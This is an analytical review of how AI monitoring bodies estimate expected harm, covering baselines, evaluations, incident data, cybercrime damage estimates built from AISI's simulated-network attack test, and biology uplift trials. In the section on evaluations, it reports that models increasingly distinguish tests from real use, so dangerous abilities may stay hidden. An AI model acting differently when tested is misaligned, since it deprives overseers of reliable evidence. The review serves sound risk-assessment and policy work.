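# Monitoring bodies and the estimation of net expected harm from advanced AI

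## What a monitoring body estimates, and from what

AI monitoring bodies gather evidence on AI systems over time to estimate the harm these systems do and to inform policy. Some are parts of a government, some belong to international organisations such as the OECD, and some are small research groups that keep databases of accidents. They study chatbots, driverless cars, programs that write software or look for security holes in it, and other systems that their makers continually update.

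A policymaker usually asks a monitoring body whether a system, released in a particular way, does more harm than good. A developer can keep a model inside the company, offer it to vetted users, open it to the public through a website or app, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which lets anyone download, run and alter it. The same model can do very different amounts of harm under these four conditions. Banerjee and Raju (2026) make this point formally in *CENTRY*, a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously. They argue that risk is not a fixed property of a model, because the probabilities of harm depend on who uses it and where.

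### Expected harm

Banerjee and Raju define the risk of an AI system as the harm one should expect from it on average:

R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω)

Here ω runs over the possible outcomes of using the system, p(ω) is the probability of each outcome, and L(ω) is a number for how much harm it involves. Nobody can list every outcome, though, and for harms that recur it is easier to sort events into kinds and count them. For each kind of event i, three quantities are enough:

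expected harm = Σ Eᵢ × rᵢ × sᵢ

The exposure E is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as conversations, miles driven, or attempted attacks. The harm rate r is the number of harmful events per opportunity, and the severity s is the average harm per event. Exposure times harm rate gives the expected number of harmful events, so the two formulas agree as long as the total harm is the sum of the harms from each event.

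Estimating exposure, harm rate and severity separately is useful because they change for different reasons. Exposure doubles when a company doubles its users. The harm rate falls when engineers fix a fault, and severity rises when a hospital starts to rely on a tool that people had used for homework. A regulator who has only the total cannot tell whether it rose because the product got worse or because more people used it.

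Severity is hard to total because deaths, stolen money and distress do not share a unit, so an analyst has to convert them into one or keep several totals side by side. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives discrimination as an example of a harm that is hard to estimate clearly even on a rough scale. Expected harm is also an average, so it hides how much the possible outcomes vary. A certainty of a thousand deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths have the same expected harm, and an estimate cannot settle whether decision-makers should treat them alike.

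### Gross, marginal and net harm

Suppose people have ten million conversations a year with a chatbot about medicine doses. One answer in a thousand leads to a minor mistake that takes away a day of the user's good health, and one in a hundred thousand leads to a serious mistake that takes away 200 days. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones.

| Step | Days of healthy life lost per year |
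|---|---|
| Minor mistakes: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1 | 10,000 |
| Serious mistakes: 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 200 | 20,000 |
| **Gross harm** | **30,000** |
| Less: mistakes the same people would have made without the chatbot | −24,000 |
| **Marginal harm** | **6,000** |
| Less: days gained because some users sought treatment earlier | −15,000 |
| **Net harm** | **−9,000** |

Gross harm is everything that goes wrong when the system is involved, which is roughly what a collection of news stories captures. Marginal harm is the part that would not have happened otherwise. Net harm also subtracts the benefits, and here it is negative because, on these numbers, the chatbot does more good than harm. The analyst must count each benefit only once. If the chatbot talks people out of mistakes they used to make, that gain is already counted in the 24,000.

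Now suppose that the country has a good telephone line staffed by nurses, and that callers' mistakes would have caused the loss of only 10,000 days. Marginal harm becomes 20,000, and even if the benefit stayed at 15,000, the net figure would change to plus 5,000. The chatbot is the same, but the net figure depends on what people would have done without it, which testing the model cannot reveal.

This makes the choice of baseline the most contestable step in the calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a workable order in which analysts first use historical frequencies and expert review to estimate each step of a harmful scenario without language models, and then add the AI. Scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control have no such baseline. Where one exists, analysts should state the increase in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*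 (2024) gives the example that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines. Some compare a new model with human performance, some with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model and some with a competitor's. The last two baselines can let risk build up across releases. If each release may add 10% to the risk of the one before, ten releases can all pass and leave the risk more than two and a half times as high as when they began. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this compounding, especially for models with open weights. Comparison with today's alternatives is still right for a single release decision, since it shows what refusing the release would achieve. A monitoring body can make that comparison and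 also measure risk against its level in a fixed year, so that a gradual rise stays visible.

### Four kinds of data

Nobody observes expected harm directly. Analysts have to piece it together from four kinds of data, each of which bears on different terms.

| Kind of data | What it consists of | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Tests, under controlled conditions, of what a model can do or tends to do | Harm rate and severity, before release |
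| Usage data | Records or surveys of how many people use a system, and for what | Exposure and benefit |
| Incidents | Events in which a system caused harm, often with near misses alongside | Harm that has already happened |
| Access data | Who can obtain a model, in what form and under what checks | Who is exposed to harm, or newly able to cause it |

Evaluations come first in time, and governments and companies have put most of their effort into them. Their weakness is that they measure what a system can do, not how people use it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about deliberate misuse: whether a system can do a harmful thing, how well it does it compared with the tools that bad actors already have, and whether anybody does it in practice. In one experiment the paper describes, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters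 to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often, so a forged letter from a constituent works nearly as well as a real one. This helps answer the second question but not the third, because the experiment doesn't measure the exposure term, which is how many forged letters people actually send.

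Experts have a poor record of estimating harm by imagining what an enemy would do. Goldstein and Sastry recount that in the 1980s, American government analysts feared the Soviets would use encryption source code to break into US networks if it became public. The trouble came instead from criminals, who used encryption to hide from the police.

Evaluations can also underestimate what a model can do. Testers may give it fewer attempts or worse tools than its eventual users will, and a better prompt may bring out an ability that months of testing missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of more than 100 experts, adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release. Results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards, a problem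 the report calls an "evaluation gap". Monitoring bodies therefore have reason to investigate further after a bad result, but can take less reassurance from a good one than it seems to offer.

Incidents have the opposite character. They are real harm, with no guesswork about intentions, but a count of them has no denominator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things together, which one can write as a product:

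reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

The reporting probability is the chance that an incident becomes known to whoever is counting. Suppose reports double in a year, from 100 to 200. If use of the system tripled and the reporting probability stayed the same, the harm rate per use fell by a third. If use was flat and the reporting probability doubled because journalists paid more attention, the harm rate did not change. Telling these cases apart requires usage data and some idea of how reporting has changed.

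That idea is hard to form. The large public databases draw on news stories, and Mengesha and colleagues note that these favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harm. Misuse is also hard to record because the people responsible try to hide it. Goldstein and Sastry expect many cases to go undetected, and if those differ systematically from the detected ones, collecting more known cases will not correct the bias.

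The record provides the least evidence about the events that matter most. Suppose AI could cause some catastrophe that has not occurred in the four years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If its probability had been p in each year, the chance of four years without it was (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5% for every p up to about 0.53. By the usual statistical standard, four years without the catastrophe are therefore not enough to rule out a yearly chance of one in two. Serious estimates are lower, but they rest on evaluations, analogies with other technologies and the judgement of specialists. The record also comes from weaker models than the ones now on sale. Near misses help a little, because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

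Usage data and access data supply what the other two sources lack, but neither is enough alone. Conversation logs show what people asked for, but seldom what they did next. Developers hold most of these logs, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers disclose little beyond anonymised summaries, so outsiders have to estimate usage from surveys, voluntary reports and public registers. Access data show who could use a model, which is a much larger group than those who will. They matter most when there are no usage data. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can run the model on their own machines unobserved, and the developer cannot recall it.

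The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on the research literature and interviews with 16 specialists, examined testing and reached a similar view. It concluded that evaluations alone cannot determine whether a model is safe, and that governments also need incident reporting and monitoring after release. Ziosi and colleagues list how to combine such different evidence in one model of risk as an open problem.

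### The case for a public body

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that governments should do all this, though companies could in principle do it themselves. Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge and Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer. They observed that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI mainly by convening experts occasionally, which was too slow. Facial recognition and deepfakes had surprised governments even though researchers had worked openly on the underlying technology for years, and much of the information was available to anyone who collected it regularly.

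Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. Their main example is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial facial analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its product in response. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found large disparities. Both studies tested products at one point in time, but companies keep changing their products, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results. They suggested pilot projects, including a national record of concrete cases of harm.

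They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would release products that harmed others, lawmakers would be caught unprepared and legislate in a hurry, and private funders would pay for measurement schemes that suited commercial interests. The last prediction is the best argument for a public body in particular, and some evidence supports it. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits of AI systems in which the developer chose the auditor, paid for the work, set its scope and in some cases could veto publication of a bad result.

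Two weaknesses in the proposal affect the estimate of harm. Whittlestone and Clark recognized that a government might set up a measurement office that no decision-maker listens to, so they advised starting with small projects for which some department had a clear need. The second weakness is in a footnote, which would limit governments to the company information an ordinary customer could learn. With that access, a public body could test a facial recognition product from outside, but it could not estimate the expected harm of a chatbot, because the number of risky conversations and the share of them that go wrong are in the developer's logs. It could run evaluations and count incidents, but it would have to guess at exposure.

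Monitoring in this sense differs from testing a model, which yields a result about one system at one date, and from regulating, which means setting and enforcing rules. Whittlestone and Clark hoped that better information would let governments intervene earlier and with a lighter touch than regulation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats risk monitoring and early warning as a separate part of a country's readiness, next to technical evaluation and to verification and compliance. One agency may monitor, test and regulate, as long as it does not treat a passed test as a finding about harm.

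Drug safety and aviation are the usual models for monitoring bodies. Regulators approve a medicine based on trials, then keep collecting reports of side effects while doctors prescribe it, because trials are too small to catch rare side effects. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes.

Much of what Whittlestone and Clark asked for now exists, but it is divided among several bodies. Britain, the United States, France, Canada, Japan and Singapore have set up AI safety institutes since 2023, mainly to test models. The American one now has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The European Union has an AI Office, and both the EU and California require some developers to report serious incidents. The governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park started the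 *International AI Safety Report*, which has appeared twice. A United Nations scientific panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) already cites. The OECD and the independent AI Incident Database have catalogued thousands of incidents from the news. Monitoring methods have developed more slowly than these institutions. Mengesha and colleagues found no validated way of monitoring AI systems after release, and no agreement on how to compare incident data from one year to the next.

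## Turning cyberattack tests into an estimate of expected harm

Cybercrime is the harm for which researchers have gone furthest in turning evaluation results into estimates of expected harm. Criminals attack computers all the time, which provides a baseline. Most of the damage can reasonably be measured in money, and testers can run a model on a practice network without hurting anyone. The research group SaferAI published a general method and nine worked models in December 2025. Half a year later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used parts of that work to estimate that the public release of a leading model would add $67.9 billion a year in harm worldwide.

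### Six steps from a benchmark to a sum of money

SaferAI's method paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, has analysts work through six steps.

1. Choose scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The lists SaferAI started from allow 560 combinations, so the authors kept the ones with a historical record or an obvious use for a language model and dropped the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites.
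2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The probability is a product, because an attack has several stages and all of them have to work.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, as the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do. In practice these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score.
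5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark result.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a spread of possible annual damage.

The exposure is the number of attackers times the number of attempts each makes. The harm rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the severity is the damage per success. This is the same calculation as before, with more detail in each term.

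SaferAI chose benchmarks largely because they take little effort to run and can be run on any model. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be better evidence, but they take a lot of effort and cover only one model, which a newer one soon replaces. Incident reports that involve AI are still too scarce to support statistics.

No data link benchmark scores to criminal behaviour, so the experts in step 5 have to estimate the link. Each expert assumes that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times in ten, then estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to succeed at one stage of an attack. They repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty. Their answers give a rough curve relating capability to the probability of success, which analysts can later use for a new model without asking the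 experts again.

In one small check on its reviewers, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring about step 3, where a knowledgeable person can compare a number with experience. The same check isn't possible for step 5, because nobody has experience of attackers using a model that doesn't exist yet.

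### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a major state conducting espionage. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that take a service offline, sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small and large firms.

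The model of ransomware against small firms is the one they worked out most fully. Without AI, it has this baseline:

10 criminal groups × 200 attempts a year × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The $0.8 million consists of about $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. These inputs are uncertain. They come largely from surveys by security companies, and recent figures for the average ransom range from about $550,000 to $2.7 million.

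Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached for the AI-assisted version agreed to take part. The model has ten factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so a full set of answers is 50 estimates per person. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts answered alone, debated their differences in an online meeting moderated by experienced forecasters, and then answered again. The process takes weeks or months.

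Human experts estimated only one scenario because the process took so much work. For the other eight, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the small-firm scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as how many more criminals would join in or how much damage each attack would do, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The human experts also disagreed most about quantities, and one gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without having looked at it.

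The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought that current tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall is a statistical artefact. Cyberattack damage is skewed, with a few very expensive cases pulling up the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which cuts off those cases and lowers the average.

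Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't react. They also did not add the nine scenarios up into a world total, because they had narrowed each one to make it easier to estimate. One of their two benchmarks, Cybench, quickly became too easy for leading models. The best model scored 55% on its 40 exercises from hacking contests when they ran their simulations. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had to exclude it because leading models scored about 93%.

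### What cybercrime costs already

A worldwide estimate of added harm requires a worldwide baseline. Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, put the cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and then built their own, mainly from surveys that ask people and businesses what they lost. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the total into $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs to businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence. The figure for individuals scales up an American survey and the one for businesses scales up a British survey, so each extrapolates from one rich country to the rest of the world. The total excludes stolen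 intellectual property and damaged reputations, which are harder to measure.

The FBI offers a much smaller but much firmer number. Its complaint centre received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues rightly treat this as a lower bound, because many victims never complain. The reported losses are about 3% of the $500 billion figure, but this isn't the probability that a loss is reported, because the FBI hears mostly from Americans, while the $500 billion covers the world and includes money spent on protection.

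Anterola and colleagues treated the $500 billion as the harm without AI. Criminals have had chatbots since late 2022, so a current estimate presumably already includes some AI-assisted crime. This is a minor problem because the interval is so wide.

### A practice network with 32 steps

Anterola and colleagues measured capability with a test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models. AISI built a simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model attempts the attack alone, usually with a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

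Models improved quickly on the test. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, released three months later, completed 16, but neither finished the test. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Mythos was the first model to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and in the same update changed GPT-5.5's score from 2 to 3.

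| Model | Full completions | Range of true success rates consistent with the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5, first figure | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

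Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. Anterola and colleagues list the models that never finished as having a success rate below 5%, but a model with a true success rate of 20% would still fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. The rise from the 2025 models to the newer Mythos is too large to be luck, but luck could easily explain the order of GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos version.

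AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the update with the newer scores, also explains that the test uses small networks with no defenders and gives the model a foothold inside at the start. A real company's security staff might notice an intruder at step 9 and remove it. However, the test also limits models to a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond that, and a determined attacker could pay for more. AISI has said it will add active defences to later versions, which would eliminate the most serious of these differences from real attacks.

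### Where the $67.9 billion comes from

Anterola and colleagues calculate the marginal harm for each kind of attack and add up the results:

added harm = Σ (N′ × P′ × h′ − N × P × h)

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the share that succeed, and h is the average harm from a successful attempt. The letters with a dash are the values with AI. The appendix divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then calculates the extra harm from a model as capable as Mythos Preview if anyone could use it through a public interface. It scales the result up or down for other release conditions. The calculation below combines the four rarest and most sophisticated kinds of attack.

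| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts | Share of extra attempts that succeed | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for logins | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2bn |
| Low-skill malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2bn |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0bn |
| Ransomware, small firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25bn |
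| Ransomware and similar, large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0bn |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0bn |
| Four rarer kinds | about 3,300 | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10bn | $0.25bn |
| **Total** | | | | | **$67.9bn** |

In the first row, for example, 20% more phishing means 16 million extra attempts. If 12% succeed, there are 1.92 million more victims, who lose $10,000 each.

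The result of the AISI test appears in just two rows, as the 60% for attacks on large firms. Those rows have 7,500 extra attempts between them at $4 million each, so the whole calculation reduces to a short formula:

added harm ≈ $49.9 billion + $30 billion × (share of test runs completed)

The estimated added harm is therefore $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the test, $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which scored 2 of 10, and $79.9 billion for a model with a perfect score. Nearly three quarters of the headline figure comes from assuming, independently of the test, that AI would increase the volume of ordinary fraud, malware and small-firm ransomware by 10 to 20%, with somewhat better success rates.

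### How much the numbers can bear

Those percentages are Anterola and colleagues' own judgement. They call every parameter in the model an illustrative prior and explain that they chose the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion. They acknowledge that the dominance of cheap, common attacks is therefore an assumption. They did not run an expert panel like SaferAI's, but they describe doing so as the next step.

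SaferAI's ransomware model allows a rough check on part of the baseline. In that model, a successful attack does $815,000 of damage, including $165,000 in ransom, so total damage is about five times the ransom. Murray and colleagues cite a count by the company Chainalysis of $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024, which would put total ransomware damage at around $4 billion. The two ransomware rows in Anterola and colleagues' baseline add up to $155 billion, almost forty times as much. Chainalysis surely misses some payments, the large-firm row includes other break-ins, and large firms may lose more for each dollar of ransom, but it is hard to explain such a large gap with these differences. If the ransomware rows are too big, either other rows are too small or the $500 billion total is too high.

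By contrast, the table lowers the estimate by counting only extra attempts. It assumes that the attackers who already make more than 100 million attempts a year keep their old success rates, although they could use the same public model. If they too reached the success rates in the first six rows, the added harm would rise by $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion. The general formula can include this increase, but the appendix leaves it out.

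The paper also treats a test score as a real success rate. It uses the 60% scored on an undefended practice network, starting from inside, as the chance of success against a large company. When the paper instead estimates this probability stage by stage, using SaferAI's figures for ransomware, it gets 8.4%, and it calls the sevenfold difference an open question. GPT-5.5's test score of 20% is lower than the 50% success rate the paper assigns to attackers without AI. These two percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5.5 makes attackers less successful. Replacing 60% with 8.4% lowers the total only to $52.4 billion, because the test contributes so little to it.

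The estimate also isn't net, because Anterola and colleagues set the help that AI gives to defenders at zero, though the same skills find and fix weaknesses before criminals reach them. To test this assumption, they reduced the harm that AI adds through common attacks by up to 75%, which lowered the total to $30.7 billion. Removing all of that added harm would leave about $18 billion. Because they applied the reduction only to harm that AI adds, the result could never be a net benefit. Defenders with AI would also stop some attacks that happen today. Preventing 14% of the existing $500 billion in harm would cancel the $67.9 billion, and at 20% the release would do more good than harm. Neither paper contains evidence on whether defenders could prevent that much.

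The uncertainty is therefore much wider than a figure given to three digits suggests. SaferAI's sixth step, the simulation that would turn ranges for each input into a range for the total, has been postponed. Varying the baseline, which scales every row, gives results from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, but that range doesn't account for uncertainty in the guesses about volume and success. Ziosi and colleagues found that little research on frontier AI produces explicit risk estimates, and that developers have no specific guidance on how to present one without reducing many possible routes to harm to a single score.

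### One billion dollars a year, or in one incident

Anterola and colleagues firmly claim only that public release of a Mythos-level model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year if the true baseline is anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The arithmetic holds up, since even if the FBI's $16.6 billion were the whole baseline, the same percentages would add about $2.3 billion.

Almost anything would pass this test. One billion is 0.2% of $500 billion, so any tool that made criminals 0.2% more productive would reach the threshold. *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point. If the annual cost is over a trillion dollars, a 1% gain in attackers' productivity does more than $10 billion of damage, and the post's author asked whether the same logic would mean banning useful improvements to ordinary software. The usual answer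 is to subtract the benefits, but nobody has done that here. GovAI's summary also starts from the $500 billion baseline but concludes, more cautiously, that a 20% increase, or $100 billion a year, would cross commonly cited damage thresholds.

The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, where it refers to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a total for the year. They acknowledge the mismatch and say they use the figure only as an order of magnitude, adding that most of their total comes from small events that never approach it. Only two of the ten kinds of attack in their table have an average harm above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure and compromise on a national scale. If only these two are counted, since they are on the scale the law addresses, the table implies about 0.0026 extra successful attacks a year,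 or one in roughly 380 years, and an expected harm of under $10 million a year.

That conclusion would also be wrong, because the tiny number depends on the assumption that Mythos gives little help to the most capable attackers, and because averages hide the rare attack that turns out far worse than others of its kind. SaferAI warns in both papers that its method probably underestimates such extremes and recommends modelling them separately. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026) does this for worms, which are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. The worst worms depend on rare software flaws that are hard to exploit. The study used past outbreaks, a model of attackers' abilities and motives, and a pilot survey of security experts and forecasters. It concluded that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers overcome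 that difficulty, the added damage would plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. A monitoring body could test whether that condition holds.

### A trigger that any single success sets off

Anterola and colleagues propose a single trigger for safeguards that would apply to every company. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by expected harm, OpenAI defines its own by what a model can do, and Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when Mythos Preview came out. Under the proposal, a company would have to add safeguards once its model's rate of full completions on the AISI network was distinguishable from zero. The token budget, the software around the model and the number of attempts would be fixed in advance.

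The paper states the rule in terms of a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the observed result. This was meant to keep the outcome from depending on one lucky run. The trigger applies when the lower end of the interval is above zero, but a single success is still enough to meet that condition, because a model that succeeded once can't have had a zero chance of success. The lower end is about 0.25% for 1 success in 10 attempts and about 0.025% for 1 in 100. It is exactly zero only when there are no successes, so the rule is equivalent to requiring at least one success.

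A single completion is meaningful because a model is unlikely to get through 32 steps by accident, but chance affects which models succeed. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty, so the number of attempts largely determines whether it needs safeguards. Fixing that number in advance stops a company from choosing it to suit the result, but chance still affects the outcome.

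If the bar were above zero, the interval would affect the result. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, a model given ten attempts would need three successes, and GPT-5.5 would pass or fail depending on which of its two published scores was used. The decision would be much steadier with 100 attempts, since a model that succeeded 20 times would have a lower end of nearly 13%. Anterola and colleagues considered a bar such as 5% and rejected it, because any particular value needs defending, while the difference between never succeeding and succeeding once is hard to dispute. That is a fair argument for a simple rule, but the rule gives up the protection against chance that they wanted the interval to provide.

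They respond to critics of the $67.9 billion harm estimate that the trigger doesn't depend on it. They argue that the step from no completions to some is a real change in what models can do, and would justify safeguards even if every dollar figure changed. They use the harm estimate only to explain why the step matters.

This protects the trigger from most of the objections above, but the estimate then contributes little to it. By the paper's arithmetic, a model that never completes the test already adds $49.9 billion a year in expected harm, fifty times the reference line. If that figure is even roughly right, safeguards introduced only after a first completion come much too late. Otherwise, the trigger has to be justified by the capability evidence alone, as OpenAI's threshold already is.

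## Trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

Biological attacks, unlike computer break-ins, are so rare that nobody can measure how often they succeed. A testing body also cannot safely stage one, whereas the UK AI Security Institute could test cyberattacks on a simulated company network. Researchers instead run uplift trials, which measure the improvement, or uplift, that comes from having AI. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, give both groups harmless tasks that need some of the same skills as an attack, and compare the results.

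A benchmark measures how well a model answers questions written by experts. The result of a trial also depends on whether a beginner knows what to ask, notices wrong answers and has the manual skill to follow the advice.

### Four successes against five

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 had only ordinary internet access. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The tasks represented steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants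 got goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The staff who judged their work did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting beginners' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

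The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had chosen a trial size that would give them a 90% chance of a significant result if 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group finished. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biology questions, also notes that the high failure rate in both groups reduced the trial's statistical power.

With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, for a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that they would have had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and 73% if it had tripled them. Recalculating with Fisher's exact test, which they used for the result itself, gives about 24% and 59%. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true success rate with AI would have had to be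 about 21%, more than three times the rate without it. Expected harm rises in proportion to the chance that an attempt succeeds, so a trial of this size could easily miss a doubling of expected harm.

The trial does rule out very large effects. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that researchers decide beforehand what size of uplift would matter, then test whether the true effect lies below it. Their example is a fivefold uplift, which the trial's upper limit of 2.62 excludes, at least for these tasks and the models of mid-2025. To rule out a doubling with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, and with so few successes without AI, a trial would need roughly 900 participants, about six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

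Several secondary results favour AI. AI users did better than the internet group on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, the easiest core task, 68.8% of AI users succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier on average. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more AI users completed the step in 21 of them. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

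These results deserve some weight, but less than their number suggests. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and they didn't correct for testing several outcomes. The 22 steps aren't independent either, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. A modest benefit is the most likely interpretation, but it's still quite possible that there was no benefit.

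### Better at the test than at the bench

Models of the same generation did far better on knowledge tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical problems in virology. The leading model of early 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

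Zhang and colleagues ran a trial that falls between a knowledge test and a laboratory trial. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which there were expert scores, though the experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes a question. But the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices' answers did not reflect everything the models could do.

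*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials, two of which took place in laboratories but were tiny. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

| Trial | People | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot study, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Trend in favour of AI, too few people to tell |
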